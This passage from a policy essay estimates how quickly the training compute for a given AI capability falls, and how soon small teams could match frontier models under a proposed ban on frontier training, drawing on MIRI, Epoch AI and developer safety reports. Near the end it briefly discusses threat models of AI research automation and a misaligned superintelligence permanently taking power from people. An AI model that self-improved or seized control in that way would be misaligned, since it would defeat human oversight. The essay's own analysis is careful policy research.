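The median of the twelve rates is 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, giving no weight to the top three scores, where only two models define each line. That average is 57×, which he rounds to 60× in his title. He expected a lower rate for the following year, the 20× in the earlier tables, because he also considered earlier studies.

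The weighted average depends heavily on the score of 45. Without it, the same weights give about 25×. The line at that score begins with Grok 3, a very large training run. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The whole field's methods did not improve tenfold in that week. The median is a safer summary because a single extreme line barely changes it.

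### Two Qwen models

Scher checked his result against two Alibaba models for which he could calculate the compute himself. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this comes to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and he added 10% for later stages of training, for a total of 8.6 × 10²⁴. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released about seven and a half months later, he calculated 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The newer model used an eleventh of the compute and beat the older one on most of the tests he used to compare them.

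An elevenfold fall would take 26 months at 3× a year, about a year at 10×, and 7.1 months at 57×. The pair therefore fits the fast estimate well, and on its own implies a rate of about 47× a year.

The comparison has a weakness, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B was eleven times cheaper to train than the older model, but its answers to the index's tests cost eleven times as much, about $38 against $3.40 at the prices Scher considered fairest. It was running in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and it produced around 60 million tokens in completing the tests, against 8.5 million for the older model.

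Thinking doesn't explain the whole saving. Scher also compared the two base models, the versions before instruction and reasoning training, and found them very close in ability, which leaves an elevenfold saving without extra thinking. But both models come from one company, which could reuse its own data and experience. Scher chose them because they were close to the most efficient models of their time, so an ordinary developer might have saved less.

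### Outliers, test scores and thinking time

In the comments on Scher's post, a critic argued that the spread of his results showed the method was unreliable. The rates at single scores ran from 1.2× to more than 19,000× when Scher used only the confident compute estimates, and one line implied a more than 10¹⁶-fold fall per year when he used every estimate. Scher replied that he didn't trust any particular number from the method either, but he thought the results showed a rate well above 3×, because even the lower ones were mostly higher than that.

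The critic also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Both used a huge amount of compute to make up for less efficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The critic withdrew the claim but remarked that the drop in the average was large for two data points.

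Even so, the critic usefully suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with wasteful and efficient leaders. A small team may find it easy to match Grok 3 but could take much longer to match a model from a laboratory with excellent methods. If the first developer to reach the danger level is efficient, a rate that includes wasteful leaders will give too early a date for small teams to catch up.

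Errors in the compute estimates also push the measured rate up. The method always selects the model with the lowest compute, so one underestimate can determine a whole line, while an overestimate for a later model usually has no effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because the database had wrong figures for two small models. He corrected the errors he found, but ordinary uncertainty in the remaining figures still biases the rate upward. Missing data may make the measured rate too low, as the critic expected, because many closed models have no reliable compute estimate.

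Test scores may also overstate the ability of newer models, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on well-known tests and test questions leak into training data. Scher accepts this as an important limitation. He adds that the index also favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as operating software tools, that hardly anyone trained for in 2023.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some evidence that capability estimates are only slightly higher when they come from tests that leading developers advertise than when they come from other tests. The difference was 0.12 units, while the frontier gains about 0.55 units a year, and random splits of the tests often produced a difference as large. The comparison covers only general ability, though, so it can't show whether a cheap model that matches an older one on exams would also match it at finding flaws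 in software.

The disagreement about thinking time is the most important for policy. Scher left the cost of running a model out of his calculation, arguing that it is small next to the budgets of many bad actors. He cited a study in which a working cyber exploit cost about $24. The Firefox exploits described earlier cost about $1,000 each, which is still little for a criminal group. The critic agreed that running costs hardly matter for the tasks models can do today, but thought they would matter for harder tasks at the edge of a model's ability. If so, training compute alone is not enough to measure what a capability costs.

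### What the estimates support

The best guess in Epoch AI's review of all these studies is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day, but he trusts its general size because several methods all produce a fall of several times a year. He also thinks progress may have sped up since developers began to invest heavily in the later stages of training, for which there is hardly any public data on compute.

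His review includes a serious criticism of his own work. The fitted equations assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could bias the result in either direction, perhaps making Ho's estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
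| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023, fitted equation | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizon, fitted equation | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models since 2023, fitted equation | 6× | 1× to 50× (three model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Cheapest models at each capability | 10× | 2× to 400× (ten capability bands) |
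| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× (twelve scores) |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each score, weighted | 57× | As above |
| MIRI | Scher's expectation for the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

The figures based on the cheapest models are higher than most from fitted equations. This is partly expected, since followers can copy leaders. But the high figures also come from short periods. Most of Scher's trend lines at the higher scores cover less than nine months, and a small team would need the trend to hold for years.

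Comparisons over longer periods give lower rates. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 1.7× a year over seven years. Ho compares GPT-3 (2020) with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025), which took the same compute to train, and derives a rate of 2× to 5× a year from their scores on a general knowledge test.

Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, the other long comparison, cost 600 times less than the original had seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better training text. These are rough guesses by someone who says he isn't an expert in training language models. If they are about right, everything except hardware cut the cost by a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9× a year.

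The same essay argues that several estimates agree on about 3× a year only by coincidence, because they cover different things. It attributes the 2024 result from Ho and colleagues mostly to two changes whose benefits grew as training runs got bigger: the switch to the Transformer, and a 2022 correction to how developers balance a model's size against the amount of training text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the usual statistical model as wrong because past gains have favoured large runs.

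A rate of 10× or more is still possible for a well-equipped company matching a rival's model within a year or so, as the Qwen pair illustrates. For a small team that has to wait several years, 3× is a reasonable, cautious assumption about what it can achieve. A regulator planning a ban should assume 10× or 20× to avoid being surprised, even though the evidence for those rates over long periods is weaker.

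### A forecast for September 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. The model scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train any model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

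Scher offered to bet on his forecast. The critic thought settling a bet would take too much time but forecast about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the same date, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. This is a fall of roughly 13×, and Scher was surprised at how close the two forecasts were.

A rate of 3× would have put the figure at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval but outside the critic's. So the critic was more confident than Scher that the measured fall would exceed 3×. But the critic added that a forecast about test scores would tend to overstate real catch-up progress, for the reasons already given.

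The date has passed, and neither forecaster seems to have published a result. Scoring the predictions would be awkward because Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the mix of tests in its index over time, and a score of 65 on a different mix doesn't indicate the same ability. A fair check would run the cheap models of 2026 on the ten tests in the 2025 index.

Even that would probably not show which forecast was better, because the two central figures differ by a factor of 1.6, while Epoch AI considers its own compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of 3 when it is confident. The result would be informative mainly if it fell far outside the expected range. For example, the fast estimates would look much weaker if the model trained with the least compute had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

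### The price of running the model

After a model is trained, its owner still pays each time it runs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this running cost falls. They took prices from April 2024 to October 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test, as recorded by Epoch AI, to get the cost of the whole test. The whole-test cost matters because newer models often cost less per token but write many more tokens.

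They then estimated how the cost changes over time for models with equal scores. Their main results include only models that were better or cheaper than any before them, since a buyer who wants a given level of performance would normally choose one of these.

| Test | Yearly fall in price, all such models | 90% interval | Open models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× |
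| Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | too few models |

The interval for software repair includes the possibility of no improvement, so the headline range of 5× to 10× a year comes from the science and mathematics tests. These are also the skills that developers advertise most.

A price can fall without any technical progress if a company accepts a smaller profit. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which many firms can compete to offer. They then removed the effect of better hardware, which they put at 30% a year. The remaining fall was about 3× a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The essay that doubts the training estimates accepts this estimate, and attributes the fall mostly to small models trained on the answers of larger ones.

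The rate depends on the level of performance. On the science test, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31× a year and that of the lowest band only 1.7×. So the price of a new ability may fall quickly at first and then much more slowly. The rate also depends on which models are included. With every open model included, not just those that set a record, the price on the science test fell 1.2× a year, and the interval again includes no change.

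Scher used prices per token to calculate a median fall in running costs of 37× a year and a weighted average of 82×. *The Price of Progress* gives lower figures, which include the extra tokens that reasoning models use and so are closer to what someone would pay for a finished task. Scher defers to those figures, and regards the trend in running costs as a small reason to expect slower progress in training than his main analysis shows.

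The best models are still expensive to run, even though the price of a given level of performance has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a typical model on these tests stayed flat or rose over the period, because developers kept releasing larger models that reason at greater length. For some models, one run of the software test cost thousands of dollars.

A small team has to pay for both training and running a model, and a developer can often reduce one cost by accepting more of the other. In the Qwen example, the newer model costs about $7.8 million less to train at MIRI's price of $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, but about $35 more for each pass through the index's tests. The older model would become cheaper overall only after more than 220,000 passes. If a team wants the answer to one dangerous question, whether it can get the capability depends on the cost of training.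 An attacker who needs a model to work on thousands of targets day and night could train it cheaply and still be unable to afford to run it.

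## Whether costs keep falling after frontier training is banned

Every rate of catch-up progress given so far comes from years when laboratories competed openly and the largest training runs kept growing. A ban would stop that growth, so a regulator who expects compute needs to keep falling 3× or 10× a year afterwards is assuming that the fall doesn't depend on large runs. No government has tried such a ban, so nobody has measured its effect. But several researchers have split past progress into its sources, and some of these depend on large runs much more than others.

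Any slowdown might also take time to appear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth slowed. That guess concerns limits on investment and chip production, but the effect of a ban could be similarly delayed, because developers would still be working out how to apply lessons from the last large runs.

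### Gains that come from bigger runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. With other innovations from the literature included, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

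Small improvements also added up to less than expected. The researchers replaced four design choices in a modern Transformer with older ones. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.4 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.3.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to the Transformer, which helps more as runs get bigger. For each design, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

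L − 1.9 = A/Cᵅ

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the older LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C to the power 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the size of the run multiplies it by about 2.4.

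Much of what looked like a steady supply of new methods was one invention, the 2017 transformer, which gave a larger advantage each year because companies kept using it in larger training runs. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text worked in a similar way at large scales. A ban on larger runs would stop these advantages from growing for everyone.

The difference in speed could be large. The Transformer's 6.3-fold and 26-fold advantages, given earlier, come from the first version of the paper, which extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP and got a yearly gain of 2.23×. The revised version changes the 6.3 to 7.9 and the yearly gain to 2.1×. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring from chips.

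Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved between 2017 and 2025 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, or about 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM, which is a one-time change.

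These numbers come from very small experiments. The Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so any figure for 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation across at least six orders of magnitude. The revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023. When the researchers raised or lowered the gap between the two exponents by a quarter and held the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also note that engineers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

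"Small" in this research also means far less compute than a small team can afford. A team with $100,000 can afford 10²³ FLOP, which is 100,000 times the 10¹⁸ in Forethought's example. At that size the team already gets most of the Transformer's advantage. Under a ban it would lose the further growth of that advantage, but this hardly matters for catching up, because the model it wants to match is also a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models of one modern design, which becomes about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs but no more efficient compared with ordinary Transformers.

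### Better data and old teachers

Larger training runs can't explain all capability gains. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but evaluations don't cover that.

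Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effect directly. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by about 1.57× a year, or 15-fold in total, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give.

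Progress from better data could continue after a ban, unlike the Transformer's growing advantage. Filtering text takes little compute, and it helps small models most because they have little capacity to waste on poor material. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for very large models, and Forethought cites a study in which it eventually does harm as compute grows. A team limited to small runs may therefore benefit from better data for longer than a leading laboratory would.

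Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from better selection are limited. They also didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress of the past two years, so their rate may be too low for the abilities that matter most to a ban.

Followers also get data by questioning stronger models, a method called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A ban on frontier training would stop the supply of new teachers, but people could keep using the old ones under MIRI's draft agreement, and anyone who had downloaded a released model could question it without the developer's permission.

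Distillation after a ban could therefore cut a team's costs only once. It would bring the team closer to the last models trained before the ban but not past them, so the team couldn't use it to reach a danger level above every existing model. If an existing model is already dangerous, distillation makes it easier for a small team to reach that level, provided the team can query the model.

A team could also start from a released model and train it further. Epoch AI lists an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that a single post-training innovation usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a new 17-fold innovation would bring it level with a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Released models already use the innovations in that study, so somebody would have to find another, but a small team could then skip most of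 the thousandfold gap without a large run of its own. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models would make that harder, although a $100,000 budget already buys that much.

### How much compute a new method needs

Finding new methods also takes compute, so a limit on compute might slow research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each, he estimated the number of operations in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware. The table adds the cost of that many operations at MIRI's price of $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP.

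| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Cost at MIRI's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | $9 |
| Transformer | Replaces the LSTM as the basic design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $40 |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies a step that keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $140 |
| FlashAttention | Does the Transformer's main calculation with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $620 |

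Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. But some need fast hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, a way to spread the training of a large model over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute limit. They could have developed about half under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without monitoring. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

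The catalogue may understate how much compute research takes. It includes only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work testing whether a method still worked in large models. It also leaves out closed laboratories and all post-training. The compute used per innovation was growing about 2.5× a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap would then stop far more innovations.

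On the other hand, these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models, which are the methods a small team would want. A laboratory has to worry that an idea that works at 10¹⁹ FLOP will fail at 10²⁶, but a team that never trains above 10²³ can ignore what happens at that scale.

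Counting innovations also treats them all as equal, although Gundlach and colleagues found that one of them accounts for most of the gain. That innovation cost $40 in compute at today's prices and was already better than the LSTM in small runs, so people working under a cap could have seen its value. Other scale-dependent methods might look unremarkable or even worse in small runs, in which case nobody working under a cap would learn that they were valuable.

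### Prohibiting the research

MIRI's draft agreement, which Barnett helped to write, caps compute and also restricts research. Its eighth article covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, and research into better AI chips. The agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not let anyone fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research.

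The draft's whitelist of approved methods for monitored runs would cover a model's design, its training algorithm and how its developers select or generate data. Prompting and other methods that don't change the model's parameters would remain unrestricted. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues worry about both the steady fall in compute needs and sudden drops. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and note that such a drop might come with little warning. They also fear that an approach other than today's deep learning could need far less compute, which would make the chip controls of little use.

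Forethought thinks that the case for banning research is weaker than the draft assumes. If most past gains depended on growing runs, a hard cap on run size already prevents similar gains, and the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues quote overstates how fast costs would keep falling. By the same reasoning, research restrictions look less useful if runs keep growing, because larger runs make good methods easier to spot. This is a good argument against using the threefold rate, but it doesn't show that costs would stop falling. The data improvements that Patel and Han measured at a constant, very small scale still made training about 1.5 times as efficient each year.

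The rule would also be hard to enforce. The whitelist applies only above 10²² FLOP, and the experiments that introduced the Transformer used a 250th of that. Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they propose interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These methods suit a laboratory with hundreds of employees, any of whom might talk, but would work less well against three friends who trust each other and have never worked for an AI company.

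It would also be difficult to say what the rule forbids, partly because it exempts specific applications, and a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a general one. The technical body could also change the boundary of restricted research at once if it saw a security risk, subject to the same thirty-day limit as its changes to the compute thresholds, so a researcher might start a project legally and find a month later that publishing the result was a crime.

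The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would also limit freedom of inquiry, and they admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their ban on teaching and publishing would apply to university courses and academic journals, and their verification plan would involve tracking researchers, which they accept a government could abuse. They respond that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow powers shared between countries would reduce the danger. They add that leaving superintelligence to a private company could give control to one to ten people.

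The nuclear precedent shows that democracies can keep some research secret, but it is an imperfect guide to AI, because a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually makes a translation program cheaper too. A ban would therefore stop more harmless work than nuclear secrecy did. The comparison with a company that controls a superintelligence persuades only readers who think superintelligence is likely without a ban. Readers who expect slower progress would see a ban as giving up academic freedom to avoid a remote danger.

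### AI in place of researchers

A model that could do research would remove much of a small team's largest cost, its salaries, and the models that exist when a ban begins would still be available.

This would most likely start with better data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. They would train small models on different selections of text and keep whichever selection gave the best scores. A team with a few chips could do this without large runs or many people.

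It is less clear how far this would take the team. In the usual model of automated research, software efficiency depends on the total research effort by people and machines so far. Doubling that total multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, where r measures the returns to effort. If r is above 1, the model allows AI systems that improve their own software to speed up without limit. Epoch AI reports very uncertain estimates on both sides of 1.

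The same model suggests that a small team working alone would struggle to make large savings in compute. If r is 1, a 20-fold saving takes 20 times as much research effort as the whole field has made to date. Even if r is 2, it takes about 4.5 times as much. A team that can run only a few copies of an AI model can't add that much effort. Companies and governments with large data centres could, and more of their chips would be free once large training runs stopped.

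Ho thinks the published estimates of r may err in both directions. They are based on software progress of only 3× a year, which he considers too low, so they may understate the returns to research. But they also include gains that came from larger runs rather than from researchers' work, which overstates the returns. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, though he says it may matter less for progress from better data. None of this measures what a few automated researchers could achieve on a few chips.

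Automated research would also weaken the enforcement plan. Interviews and whistleblowers reveal what people are doing, but an automated research programme running on sixteen chips may involve only one person. Governments would have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they were reassured that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially. That reassurance holds only if the same is true of the models that exist when a ban begins.

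### The thousandfold gap with a frozen frontier

If compute needs fall threefold a year, the team that spends $100,000 a year could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run after 4.6 years. The table shows how long this would take if software progress slowed after a ban. The 1.5× rate is close to what Patel and Han measured for data and recipes together, and 1.9× is Forethought's figure for compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

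The date also depends on how fast chip performance per dollar improves. Barnett uses an older Epoch AI estimate of 1.3× a year. Heim and Koessler's figure, a doubling every two years, is about 1.41× a year, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 1.49×. The last column is for a ban that also stops chips from getting better or cheaper, as MIRI's limits on chip research might.

| Yearly software gain | Chips improve 1.49× | Chips improve 1.41× | Chips improve 1.3× | Chips don't improve |
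|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 5.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.9× | 6.6 years | 7.0 years | 7.6 years | 10.8 years |
| 1.5× | 8.6 years | 9.2 years | 10.3 years | 17 years |
| None | 17 years | 20 years | 26 years | Never |

At 1.5× a year, the team reaches the capability in about nine years. If only chips improve, it takes around twenty. The rate of chip improvement hardly mattered in the earlier tables, but without software progress, changing it moves the date by nine years.

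Distillation would bring these dates forward by a fixed amount. If the team can query the model it wants to match, and this cuts its costs by a factor of five, it would arrive after 6.6 years instead of 8.6, assuming yearly gains of 1.5× from software and 1.49× from chips. With a saving as large as DistilBERT's, it would need a little over four years.

The table covers only cost, but under a ban the team also faces a legal limit on compute and the risk that inspectors notice the run. After 8.6 years the team can afford the run, but it still takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the draft's legal limit. If the compute required falls 1.5× a year, the run drops below 10²⁴ FLOP after 11.4 years and below 10²² after nearly 23. If only chips improve, the run stays at 10²⁶ FLOP however cheap it becomes, and inspectors still have a good chance of noticing it.

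A team that ignored the law and used the sixteen H100s it could keep without monitoring would also have to wait much longer. At the threefold rate, waiting for better methods and then training would take about six years. At 1.5× a year, the quickest plan would take about thirteen, with nearly eleven years of waiting and two and a half of training.

All of these dates assume smooth progress. A single discovery that cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite for the Transformer, would shorten the time until the run fits under 10²⁴ FLOP from 11.4 years to 6.5.

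## Whether the danger level can be located

Every date in the last table depends on the illustrative assumption that the dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A government that wants to ban a fixed level of capability has to decide which ability it fears, find out which models have it, and estimate how much compute it takes to train a model with that ability.

### Three candidates

Three levels of ability come up most often. At the misuse level, a model can seriously help someone who wants to cause mass harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a pathogen. At the research-automation level, AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. At the superintelligence level, a system could defeat any human attempt to stop it.

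Scher and colleagues distinguish the dangers of misuse and superintelligence by whether people could recover. They think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from misuse, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take power from people permanently. They worry about research automation because AI systems that do AI research might produce far superhuman successors within months or a few years. The main purpose of their draft agreement is to prevent superintelligence, so it tries to halt progress before AI research is automated.

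Small teams matter for a different reason at each capability level. Where the fear is misuse, a team might attack people itself or publish a model without safeguards, and either would take few chips once it had the model. If the model could do AI research, a team with few chips would still add little to the world's total research. The greater worry is that many people would have such a model, which MIRI expects would make a ban on research harder to verify. One team with one superintelligent system would be enough to cause the catastrophe that Scher and colleagues fear.

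The levels also imply different dates. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year from 10²⁶ FLOP, and a leading laboratory automates AI research in two years with the largest run at that time. The team that spends $100,000 a year would match that model about eight years from now if compute needs fall threefold a year, or in five and a half years if they fall tenfold. It would match today's best model in 4.6 or 2.6 years, respectively. The estimates of eight and five and a half years are probably too long, because a laboratory that had automated its research would find methods that need less compute faster than these rates assume.

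### Where developers placed their models in 2026

Leading developers write capability thresholds into their safety policies. When a model reaches one, the company has to add safeguards but may still release the model. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category, High and Critical.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra met this definition. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did, the first model it has placed at that level.

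OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it run up to 64 subagents, without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the public version's protections, and it adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also turned new flaws in a hardened operating system into a working exploit within 12 hours. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so a stricter reader of the same results could have kept Astra at High.

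In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treats Astra as High, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI relies on four tests of laboratory knowledge. For three, it sets the threshold at about the score that the top fifth of human experts reach, and for the fourth it uses the experts' most common answers. Because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some of these questions, it also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer.

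| Test | Mark | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two tests based on the answers it gives, and three when OpenAI also counts its refusals. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. It calls the High rating a precaution and says laboratory trials with people might change the rating.

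Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, all released between June and September 2026, above CB-1 and below CB-2.

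Anthropic is less sure of the CB-2 result than it used to be. It called its finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported that Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he asks what score would ever put a model above it. MCNAIR said in an outside review that Anthropic's finding for Mythos 5.1 depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Few governments could repeat those evaluations for every new model, and nobody is likely to run them on a small team's model.

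The thresholds have also moved. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the definitions for both research automation and novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording on weapons covers only whether a model can replace scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it could help. *Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model, describes a broader change in February, when the company began to put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. That approach may be sensible for a company, but a ban needs a definition that the regulated companies can't change.

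### How much research counts as automated

No developer has reported reaching its threshold for research automation. Anthropic says Opus 5 is not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them, still below OpenAI's provisional mark for High.

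The evidence behind these findings is weakening. A security blog's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic still rates the risk as low but with less confidence, because models now score near the maximum on its best task-based tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this, and relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

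In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Mowshowitz reports a later METR estimate that AI has made research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. If a government set the limit at a doubling, this estimate couldn't show whether Anthropic had passed it.

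Even so, some developers now want legal limits at this level. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable ones. Inspectors could visit the staff and computers of the companies such a law would cover, but a small team with a copied or downloaded model would be much harder to inspect.

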